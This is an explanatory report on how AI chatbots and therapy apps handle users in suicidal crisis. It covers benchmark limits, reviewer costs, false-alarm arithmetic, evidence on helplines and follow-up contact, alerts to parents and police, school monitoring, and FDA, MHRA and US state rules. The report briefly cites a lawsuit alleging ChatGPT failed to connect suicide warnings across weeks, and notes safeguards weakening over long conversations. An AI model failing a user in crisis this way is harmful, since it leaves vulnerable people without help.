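VERA-MH evaluates only the text a model produces, not pop-ups or any human response. A model could therefore receive a poor rating for leaving out a helpline that Claude's banner or Gemini's panel would show a real user. Two chatbots that gave identical replies would receive the same rating even if only one then alerted a friend.

This makes text-based tests especially unsuitable for choosing between whole protocols. They can show whether ChatGPT's model asks about suicidal thoughts, but not whether OpenAI's reviewers read the conversation within an hour or whether the trusted contact receives the alert. A person sends every message on Sonar, so testing only the software's suggested replies would miss most of the protocol.

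VERA-MH also treats each conversation as new, so it can't detect a failure to connect warnings across weeks, which is central to the Raine family's case against OpenAI. And a 30-turn conversation can't show what happens to a safeguard after hundreds of turns.

Testing an outside notification requires someone to receive it, as in the simulated crises on Alongside and Sonar. Researchers could test Trusted Contact the same way by naming a colleague as the contact and recording how long the alert takes to arrive at different times of day. They would need to run few tests, because each one would take reviewers' time away from real crises.

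Even a complete simulation could not show what happens to a person afterwards. Common Sense Media did not examine in its November assessment whether helplines work, whether teenagers follow advice to seek help, or how they fare in the long term. Only research with real users can answer those questions, but trials have often excluded the people who most need a crisis protocol. Moore and colleagues point out that even the Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts.

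Threats to other people have received even less attention. VERA-MH doesn't cover them, and neither do the scenarios used by Moore and colleagues or by Brewster and colleagues. Bentley and colleagues list harm to others as a possible extension, which would need its own validation with clinicians.

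## What human review costs, and whether contacting someone helps

If OpenAI had people read every ChatGPT conversation that suggested suicidal planning, it would need thousands of full-time reviewers, and most of the flags could be false alarms. It is less clear whether contacting someone afterwards helps. Trials suggest that follow-up by professionals prevents some repeat suicide attempts, but the people in those trials had already attempted suicide. An automated message to a friend or parent is a different measure and is largely untested.

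### How many reviewers ChatGPT would need

By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency report ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025, that is 1.8 million people a week. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each of them:

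1.8 million × 5 minutes = 9 million minutes = 150,000 hours

150,000 hours ÷ 40 hours a week = 3,750 full-time reviewers

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what OpenAI needs. The percentage is a year old and the five minutes are an assumption. The calculation also leaves out breaks, holidays and training, and it holds only if the software flags exactly the right people, once each.

OpenAI describes human review of self-harm flags only for users with a linked parent or a trusted contact, which spares it most of this work. If 1% of users had one, and they were as likely as anyone else to discuss suicide, reviewers would have 18,000 people a week to check, which would take about 38 full-time staff. If 20% of users had one, OpenAI would need 750 full-time staff. The company says it wants more people to adopt these features, which would raise the cost of review.

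Following up on an alert takes longer than reading it. In the study of the wellness chatbot Sona, counsellors made up to four phone calls over several days for a single alert, sent emails and texts, and documented every attempt. Glasner and colleagues report that the second group of 650 people generated 284 alerts, 234 from a questionnaire and only 50 from conversations. These participants all had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so an assistant that people mostly use for other things would generate fewer alerts per user. But no company could handle each alert in five minutes if its staff also had to reach the person.

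### Most flags would be false alarms

A formula shows how much the rarity of real cases matters:

share of flags that are right = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of users or conversations with a real crisis, d is the share of real cases the detector catches, and f is the share of other users or conversations it wrongly flags. The table assumes a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It uses two values for p, OpenAI's 0.15% and the 2.8% of conversations that centred on self-injury or suicide in Wysa's crisis study.

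| | At OpenAI's share | At Wysa's share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 users | 100,000 conversations |
| Real cases | 150 | 2,800 |
| Real cases flagged | 135 | 2,520 |
| False alarms | 999 | 972 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 72% |

The two columns differ because of the number of real cases. The detector is equally accurate in both, and the number of false alarms hardly changes.

The two shares count different things, so the table doesn't compare the products. OpenAI counts people who show explicit signs of planning or intent in a given week, while Wysa counts conversations on a much broader subject. Someone can have dozens of conversations with ChatGPT in a week, with only one about suicide. OpenAI's figure falls to 0.05% when it counts messages instead of people, even though the message count includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

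False alarms also increase the number of reviewers needed. With this detector, ChatGPT's reviewers would receive about 1.6 million correct flags and 12 million false ones a week. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 28,000 full-time reviewers rather than 3,750. Each week, they would also read the private conversations of 12 million people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning.

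A better detector would help, but for half its flags to be right at OpenAI's share of 0.15%, it could wrongly flag only about one user in 740. In its outside test, Sona's classifier caught every case of active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only about one in 155 risk-free conversations. Even with those results, only about 19% of its flags would be right at OpenAI's share, and ambiguous conversations would probably lower that figure.

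Adding a second check is more promising. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 92% of the remaining flags would be correct, but both checks would flag only 81% of real cases. In practice, the errors would be related, since the second system may well misread the same veiled remarks as the first.

### Helplines and safety plans

Most protocols end with a helpline number, so it matters whether calling one helps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found less suicidal distress after calls, though they measured it in different ways.

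That is encouraging, but several of the studies compared the same callers before and after the conversation. People tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have calmed down without the call. The callers had also chosen to call, so the results may not apply to people who are only shown a number on a screen. Few people in crisis on Wysa chose to call.

The evidence for safety planning is stronger. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that safety planning among adults is associated with a 43% lower risk of suicide attempts and deaths (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). In a trial that randomised whole emergency departments, screening more adults for suicide risk and making more safety plans also reduced later suicides and suicide-related health care visits by 43%. Studies of young people have been smaller and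 less rigorous.

In the study of US veterans, which combined a plan with phone calls, patients were also about twice as likely as those who had usual care to attend an outpatient mental health appointment, according to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*. The combination may work partly because someone keeps in touch until the patient gets treatment, and Wysa's plan doesn't include anyone to do this.

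### Follow-up after a suicide attempt

The broadest evidence on contacting people comes from *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026). It reviews 36 randomised trials with 9,552 adults who had attempted suicide. The interventions ranged from a few sessions of therapy to phone calls and postcards.

Across the 23 trials that reported repeat attempts, the odds ratio was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 20 in 100 patients would otherwise have attempted suicide again, this would reduce the number to about 15. Suicidal thoughts also fell slightly. Homan and colleagues rate the evidence on repeat attempts as moderately certain, but a statistical correction for possibly missing studies moved the odds ratio to 0.84, which is compatible with no effect. They doubt the correction is reliable when trials differ this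 much.

An earlier analysis, *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts*, found a larger effect. Patients whom staff kept contacting after emergency care had a relative risk of 0.48 for another attempt within six months. That result comes from only two trials with 984 patients, and in one of them case managers coordinated the patients' care and encouraged them to continue treatment.

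A chatbot alert isn't much like either of these. Only one of the trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed used digital technology, and every intervention included at least one follow-up contact with a professional. They also give no estimate of how calls, letters and postcards alone affected repeat attempts.

"Caring contacts" look more like an automated message. They are short notes that express concern for the patient and ask for nothing in return, and services typically send them over one to two years, according to *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*. In the original trial, Motto and Bostrom randomised 845 patients who had refused further treatment after a psychiatric hospital stay. Significantly fewer of those who received the contacts died by suicide in the first two years.

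Later results were mixed. The editorial *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* reports that a meta-analysis that added five studies found no overall reduction in suicide. At two years, two studies found a lower risk and one found a higher risk. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, however, cites a larger review that found caring contacts generally effective against suicidal behaviour. The two conclusions are compatible because suicides are much rarer than attempts, so a real effect on them is harder to detect. The same article describes a trial in which suicidal military personnel who received the messages by text did better than those with usual treatment on some measures, including the number of attempts.

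Other groups may benefit less. A 2026 review, *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, reports that the trial of one contact-based programme, Contact+Connect, found no significant effect on suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts.

Caring contacts and Trusted Contact differ mainly in who receives the message. A caring contact goes to the person at risk from a service they know, while Trusted Contact alerts a friend, who then has to work out what to say. The trials support the idea that contact from another person can help, but they don't show how often an alert leads a friend to get in touch, or whether hearing from an untrained friend helps as much as hearing from a clinic.

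### What parents do with an alert

In *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. About 32% first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk.

Most parents reacted quickly and sensibly. About 70% saw the alert within five minutes, and 76% asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts. About a third searched for or locked away dangerous items at home, a step therapy apps tend to leave out. Few punished the child or ignored the problem.

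Some parents' responses might have made things worse. Nearly a third restricted their child's phone use, which a teenager could easily take as punishment for feeling suicidal. About a quarter said the alert had damaged their child's trust in them, although 62% thought it had improved the relationship overall.

These results are probably too favourable. The parents volunteered for a study about mental health, and Burke and colleagues did not survey the children. They also left out parents who weren't worried by the alert, so the survey provides little evidence about the effects of false alarms. The parents had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each since subscribing. With that many alerts, some parents may stop taking them seriously.

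### Police checks and forced examinations

Several protocols use police as a last resort, and the evidence on them is the thinnest. *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises* examined how Dutch police responded to mental health crises involving 321 people. In about half the cases, officers handled the crisis themselves, for example by calming the person or phoning a relative. They contacted mental health services in 27% of cases and another care service in 10%, and took 14% of the people to a crisis centre at the police station.

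So a police visit can end without force, and it can lead to care. But these figures cover only what officers did, and they come from a city system with a crisis centre open around the clock. Sweden doesn't even have reliable statistics on how often its police respond to suicidal crises, according to *Competencies required when police patrol officers encounter people in suicidal crisis*.

Swedish police can also take someone to a psychiatric evaluation against their will, so a request to check on a person may lead to more than the requester intended. In the United States, school monitoring alerts have contributed to involuntary examinations of children. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many of these children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging, according to Fortune (2025). Boyd is an advocate describing cases he knows about,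 and his account isn't enough to establish how often examinations do harm or prevent a death. The harm he describes is still a reason to require strong evidence of immediate danger before calling the police.

### What schools and Facebook have already tried

Software scanned young people's writing for signs of suicide before chatbots became popular. Bark, one of the largest providers, covered more than 5 million children in over 2,600 US school districts, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*.

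Its competitor Gaggle follows much the same steps as an AI company with human review. An algorithm flags something a student has written on a school account or device and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's staff. If they think it may be serious, they alert the school, by phone in an emergency. If nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student, according to The Seattle Times and AP's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*.

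Results from Lawrence, Kansas, suggest that many false alarms get past human review. Fortune reports that the school district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. According to Gaggle's description of its procedure, its staff had already screened these alerts. Gaggle also flags bullying and violence, so the two-thirds figure isn't a false-alarm rate for suicide alone.

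The workload also moved from the company to the schools. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that Lawrence received nearly 190 alerts within the first few weeks, many outside school hours, and that the superintendent acknowledged staff were unprepared. OpenAI's alerts similarly leave the hardest work to a parent or friend with no training.

Monitoring also creates sensitive records. While investigating the software, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents by mistake after a records request. Anyone with the link could read the files without a password, according to Newsday. Students in Lawrence have sued the district over what they call "drag-net searches" of their work, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. An AI company that keeps flagged conversations for review runs the same risk of a leak, and those conversations are far more intimate.

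Yet alerts sometimes reach families who did not know their child was at risk. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who received three or four alerts a month, told The Seattle Times and AP that the software was good at catching suicide and self-harm and gave the school a way to offer families help. That is one person's judgement, but it fits Burke and colleagues' finding that many parents learn of the danger from software.

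Meta runs a larger operation but provides less evidence. It averaged about 52 emergency referrals a day for Facebook and Instagram posts in 2025, so a global platform can find local responders for many cases. But outsiders don't have the responders' findings, so they can't calculate a false-alarm rate even as rough as the one for Lawrence. Before Meta extends these referrals to private chats with Meta AI, it could at least report how many led to contact with the person and how many of those people needed help.

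### Does fear of being reported keep people silent?

The main objection to outside notification is that people who expect to be reported will stop talking. No study seems to have measured this among chatbot users, but there is evidence from other settings. Burke and colleagues cite research showing that between 35% and 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm have never told their parents. Fear of hospitalisation is among the reasons these young people give. The Vancouver counsellor said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged".

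Doctors once asked patients to sign "no-suicide contracts", promising not to harm themselves. According to *Safety Planning*, there is no evidence that these worked, and patients may have hidden suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing their clinician. Alerts differ from contracts, but they also give people a reason to hide such thoughts from someone they might otherwise have told.

However, if nobody acts on a disclosure, the person may remain in just as much danger. If they have told no one else, the chat may be the only sign of that danger. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, youth helpline staff describe breaking confidentiality for the same reason when a caller is at imminent risk, though they can't do so without a name and location.

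Sona's users also seem to have tolerated the calls. Many kept using the chatbot after an alert, and one participant said that knowing someone was monitoring the conversations "made me respect the app more". But people can keep using an app while avoiding the subject that triggered a call, and those who agreed to an interview may have minded the calls least.

How much silence would be too much depends on what the chatbot achieves without an alert. Let b be the average benefit of confiding in it, a the extra benefit that an alert brings, and s the share of users who stop confiding because of alerts. Alerts do more good than harm if:

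a > b × s ÷ (1 − s)

If a fifth of users stopped confiding, an alert would need to add at least a quarter of the benefit that confiding already brings. If half stopped, it would need to add at least as much as confiding does. Nobody knows any of these values, and the formula treats all users alike, although those who stop confiding could be the ones in most danger. It does show that the two sides disagree about how much confiding already helps. Someone who thinks a sympathetic chat and a helpline number keep people alive should worry more about users going silent than someone who thinks they achieve little.

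Evidence from other settings makes it credible that alerts lead people to hide suicidal thoughts, especially when the alerts go to parents or the police, but it doesn't justify never contacting anyone. Fewer users should hide their thoughts if they have agreed to the alert and chosen who receives it than if they can't refuse it. OpenAI could check this by showing prompts for Trusted Contact to a random selection of users and comparing how often each group mentions suicide afterwards. If users who saw the prompt mentioned it less often, that would suggest some had begun to hide it.

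### When the contact is the source of danger

All of this assumes that the contact wants to help. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent hits them, and an adult because a partner controls their phone and money. Alerting that parent or partner could lead to more abuse, or give them evidence to use against the user in a custody dispute.

Alerts to parents carry the greater risk, because the teenager doesn't choose who receives them. OpenAI and Meta leave the transcript out of these alerts, so they don't show parents what their child said about them. But parents still learn that their child has been talking about suicide, and may demand to see the conversation. Even well-meaning parents can respond badly. In the survey by Burke and colleagues, between 4% and 9% of parents reminded their child how good the child's life was or how much the parents had done for them.

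Adults choose their own trusted contact, which removes much of the danger, but a controlling partner can insist on being chosen. A contact who was safe when the user enrolled may also have become the cause of the crisis, and a person in crisis is unlikely to think of changing the setting.

Software would be bad at spotting signs of abuse, because they may be in a conversation from weeks earlier or in a single remark about being afraid to go home. Reviewers should therefore look for them before sending any alert, even if this takes longer than five minutes. If they find any, they need someone else to contact. A school can ask a counsellor to speak to the student privately, and Sonar's staff can decide against phoning home. If ChatGPT users could name two trusted contacts instead of one, and choose which should be alerted first, OpenAI's reviewers would at least have an alternative.

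## What regulators require of each kind of product

Medical-device regulators first consider what a company intends its product to do. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression therefore faces device rules that ChatGPT does not, even if people use both in the same way. Newer US state laws apply to chatbots whether or not they are medical devices, and the laws in California and New York require a crisis protocol.

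### How a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing on generative AI in mental health for outside advisers. The agency chooses not to enforce its rules for a middle group of low-risk devices.

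Slides from the FDA (2025) give an example of each:

- An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device.
- An app that offers patients diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" is a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements.
- An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment supervised by a clinician, is a device that the FDA oversees.

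A wellness claim can keep a product outside FDA regulation, and most mental health apps in the app stores are wellness products that the agency has never reviewed. But the FDA can look beyond the label and judge a product's intended use by its design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. An app that took users through a course of treatment for depression could be a medical device even if its maker called it a wellness tool.

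Companies whose products need FDA review have three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, they show that a product is as safe and effective as a device already on the market. The De Novo route is for products of low to moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness.

The FDA expects makers to identify and control the hazards of their own product, but it describes no fixed crisis protocol for any of these routes. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Pamela Scott, one of the agency's speakers, listed missed crises among the hazards of generative therapy devices. Makers must also report certain adverse events after a device goes on sale. So a device maker, unlike the maker of a wellness app, has to justify its crisis protocol to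 someone outside the company.

### Breakthrough designation is not approval

The FDA gives Breakthrough Device designation to products that might treat or diagnose a serious condition better than existing options. The company gets more contact with agency staff during development and priority review when it applies for authorisation. The company still has to apply, and the designation does not mean the FDA has found the product safe or effective.

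Woebot Health received the FDA's breakthrough device designation for WB001, its programme for postpartum depression. Wysa received it in 2022 for a product for adults with chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. In a November 2025 briefing, the FDA stated that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorised was for mental health, so it had authorised neither product by then.

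The FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of them a chatbot. At least one covered postpartum depression, the condition Woebot Health had chosen, so a device for that condition could pass the review. The FDA had not endorsed the way Woebot or Wysa handled a crisis.

### What the FDA's advisers said about crises

At a meeting on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy and would use it alone at home. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, which left ChatGPT and its competitors largely out of the discussion.

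The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) gives the main suggestions on crisis handling. A clinician should assess the patient before prescribing the chatbot, and the two should have a plan in case symptoms get worse. Developers could add a "single tap" button to reach further support, including emergency services. The label should contain crisis information.

The plan is the most useful of these because, before anything goes wrong, it brings in someone who knows the patient. A button like Wysa's SOS helps only if the patient presses it.

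The committee also wanted better evidence than earlier therapy chatbot trials had produced. According to the FDA's minutes, members asked developers to measure how often a device misses a safety event, to exclude as few people as possible from trials, and to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list. Woebot's trials excluded people at higher risk of suicide, and Therabot's used a waiting list as the comparison. A developer following this advice would have to recruit some of the people most likely to need the crisis protocol, with clinicians supervising at first.

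Members were much more worried about selling such a chatbot without a prescription. They thought current AI systems could not reliably detect suicidality in people no clinician had diagnosed. They wanted any device proposed for nonprescription use to stop or escalate when it was uncertain or the risk was high. They were hesitant about unsupervised use by children and by people at risk of severe depression or suicide, according to *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

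A committee member, Dr Liran, asked how regulators could stop companies from promising human oversight and then hiring too few people. Chase Chick, whose company's app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm, replied that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. He also wanted those professionals held accountable for failures. This would be unfair to individual clinicians if the company set their workload, so the company should be responsible for hiring enough of them.

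The committee's advice to the FDA is not binding. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) reports that the agency updated its guidance on general wellness products and clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, and describes the update as a relaxation of the rules. The wellness guidance determines which low-risk products the FDA leaves alone, and is separate from the crisis standards the committee discussed.

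### The British test: medical purpose and functionality

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Under its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, revised in July 2026, a product is likely to be a device if it has both a medical purpose and "high functionality". Software has high functionality if it uses AI or gives personalised replies, and the MHRA's examples include an AI therapist. Software that only stores information, passes it on, shows fixed content or does a calculation that is easy to check has low functionality.

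Parts of the same crisis protocol can fall into different functionality categories. A button that opens a fixed list of helplines would have low functionality, while a classifier that reads messages for signs of suicide would have high functionality because users can't easily check its results. The MHRA treats a messaging service in which a person answers every message as low functionality, but an algorithm that tells staff which users are at high risk as high functionality. On that reasoning, a service like Sonar would have high functionality because of its risk flags, even though people send all the messages.

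The MHRA also counts assessing risk and predicting a crisis among the tasks that can give software a medical purpose. A company that advertises its app's crisis detection may therefore weaken its claim that the app is a wellness product. That gives companies an incentive to say little about a safety feature that users should know about. The MHRA could remove this incentive by stating that a safety check does not by itself make a wellness app a medical device.

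In Britain, an app can count as a medical device even if its website describes it as a wellness product. In one of the MHRA's examples, a company calls its app a wellbeing product, but its social media posts suggest that the app reduces the risk of depression, or doctors regularly recommend it for moderate depression. The company must then either treat the app as a medical device or stop both the posts and the recommendations. Use in an NHS service also suggests a medical purpose, so Wysa would struggle to present the version that NHS Talking Therapies uses as a wellness product.

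The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) states that general-purpose models, by contrast, are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers direct them only at general purposes and make no medical claims. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health goes beyond general purposes because it gives advice based on a user's medical records. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported that when OpenAI launched the product, it held it back from the UK and the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures. Ordinary ChatGPT stayed available, although people also ask it about their health.

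### When a company can certify itself

Some products regulated as medical devices do not need independent review. In Great Britain, a therapy chatbot that treats people but does not diagnose them can fall into Class I, the lowest class. Its maker certifies the product itself and registers it with the MHRA. Under EU rules, which apply in Northern Ireland, almost all mental health software that counts as a device is in Class IIa or higher and needs approval from an independent body.

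Many app stores treat the United Kingdom as a single market, so the MHRA tells makers who sell through them to meet the rules for both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. A consumer therapy app that counts as a medical device may therefore need independent approval, even if the rules for Great Britain alone would not require it.

HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, reported in May that draft British rules would let a company self-certify a chatbot designed to treat severe mental illness, putting it in the same category as a walking stick. This seems backwards for crisis handling. Software that only estimates whether someone has depression could face closer scrutiny than a chatbot that person talks to every night, although the person is far more likely to tell the chatbot about a suicide plan.

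The MHRA's guidance covers which products count as medical devices and does not require a crisis protocol. The regulator has begun to address safety in other ways. It has made clearer on its Yellow Card website that anyone can report problems with digital mental health tools, as they can with other medical products. According to its *Digital Mental Health Technology* programme page, the MHRA is also sponsoring a standard for clinical studies of these tools, which is due in early 2027 and will cover safety measures and the choice of participants.

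### What the NHS asks of suppliers

Companies that supply software to the NHS in England face two further sets of expectations. One is the clinical-safety standard DCB0129, which applies to makers of health IT systems whether or not the product is a medical device. The maker must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

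The hazard log for a therapy chatbot would obviously include missed disclosures of suicidal thoughts. The company would have to estimate how likely a missed disclosure is and how much harm it could do, then record what it has done to reduce the risk. The standard does not specify how to reduce the risk, so one supplier might rely on a helpline list and another on staff who phone the patient, provided each could defend its choice. A companion standard, DCB0160, puts similar duties on the NHS organisation that introduces the software, and work under that standard is the right place to decide who reads alerts overnight.

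The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, sorts digital health products into three tiers by function. Tier A covers software that helps services run, tier B products that inform people or help them communicate, and tier C products that treat, diagnose or guide care. A therapy chatbot would normally belong in tier C, where NICE expects the strongest evidence that a product works. NICE also expects safeguarding assurances when users may be vulnerable, but it does not prescribe a sequence of steps for handling a crisis.

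Neither framework covers someone who opens ChatGPT at home or downloads a therapy app on their own, because no NHS body has bought the product for them. But a company that also sells its therapy app to the NHS may well use the same safety process for both versions.

### State laws that apply to chatbots directly

Several US states have passed laws that don't depend on whether a chatbot is a medical device. The table describes four of them as enacted in 2025. The judgements about which products each law covers are interpretations of its definitions, not court rulings.

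| Law | ChatGPT covered? | Wysa's consumer app covered? | Crisis protocol required? | Human review of crises required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
| New York, AI companion law | Arguable | Probably | Yes | No |
| Illinois, therapy law | Only if offered as therapy | Only if it amounts to therapy | No | No |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Only if presented as mental health care | Possibly | No | No |

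SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT remembers users and many people confide in it, so it would be hard to argue that this exclusion applies to it.

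Operators in California must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals the chatbot made and what protocols they have. People harmed by a violation can sue.

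Publication is useful because it lets outsiders compare protocols without relying on what companies choose to announce. The referral count is less informative because it leaves out users who needed a referral but didn't get one. SB 243 also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. An operator that used the Columbia scale would have reason to show a helpline to an adult who writes that they do not want to wake up.

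New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Wysa's mood check-ins fit this definition fairly well. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is primarily a tool for research and efficiency, a category New York exempts.

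Displaying a helpline number can satisfy the main requirement of both laws. Neither requires a confirmation step, a safety plan, a person to read the conversation or a message to anyone else. Both laws cover only danger to the user. Companies' own policies govern threats against others, and it is unsettled whether a therapist's duty to protect could ever extend to these companies.

Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make independent treatment decisions. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Nevada forbids companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing mental health care, or offering one programmed specifically to do what a licensed professional does. Neither law specifies what a chatbot must do when a user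 is suicidal. A company can comply by changing its marketing or leaving the state, and its former users may turn to a general-purpose assistant.

### Does regulation favour the less regulated product?

Critics argue that these rules reward companies for not admitting what their products do. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules. The research institute wants regulators to consider whether a chatbot acts like therapy.

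There is good evidence for the complaint. Woebot's founder blamed the app's closure on the cost of FDA authorisation, while ChatGPT, which needed no authorisation, went on talking to far more suicidal people. A test based on intended use also suits language models badly. Participants in an MHRA workshop noted that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a model produces, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. A company can sincerely intend to sell a general assistant that ends up conducting therapy.

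Consumer wellness apps fall into the same regulatory category as ChatGPT by their makers' choice, so the rules do not neatly separate therapy apps from assistants. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app called Ash for stress and relationship problems, told the FDA's advisers that existing safeguards were enough for low-risk wellness products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, countered that the two categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her argument is stronger on crisis protocols, because the danger a person faces in a crisis does not depend on why they downloaded the app.

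Device status also has some commercial advantages. Bradley Karlin, of the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the meeting that insurers tend to favour prescription products cleared by the FDA and do not yet pay for standalone chatbots. The maker of an authorised product can claim that it treats an illness and be paid for it. These advantages may not make up for the cost of trials, especially when people can discuss the same illness with a free assistant.

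California's law gives ChatGPT and Wysa much the same duty to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, which narrows the gap between them. New York's law may do the same, depending on how courts read its definition. The lawsuits against OpenAI add pressure whether or not a product is a medical device. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the committee that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against claims from harmed customers.

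The gap between therapy apps and general-purpose assistants is wider in Illinois and Nevada, where restrictions fall mainly on companies that openly offer mental health care. An assistant can discuss the same problems as long as nobody markets it as a therapist. California imposes a duty on both kinds of product, but a general assistant can meet the basic requirement by recognising a suicidal message and showing a phone number. A company that wants to treat depression may have to run clinical trials, control the risk of a missed crisis and report adverse events.
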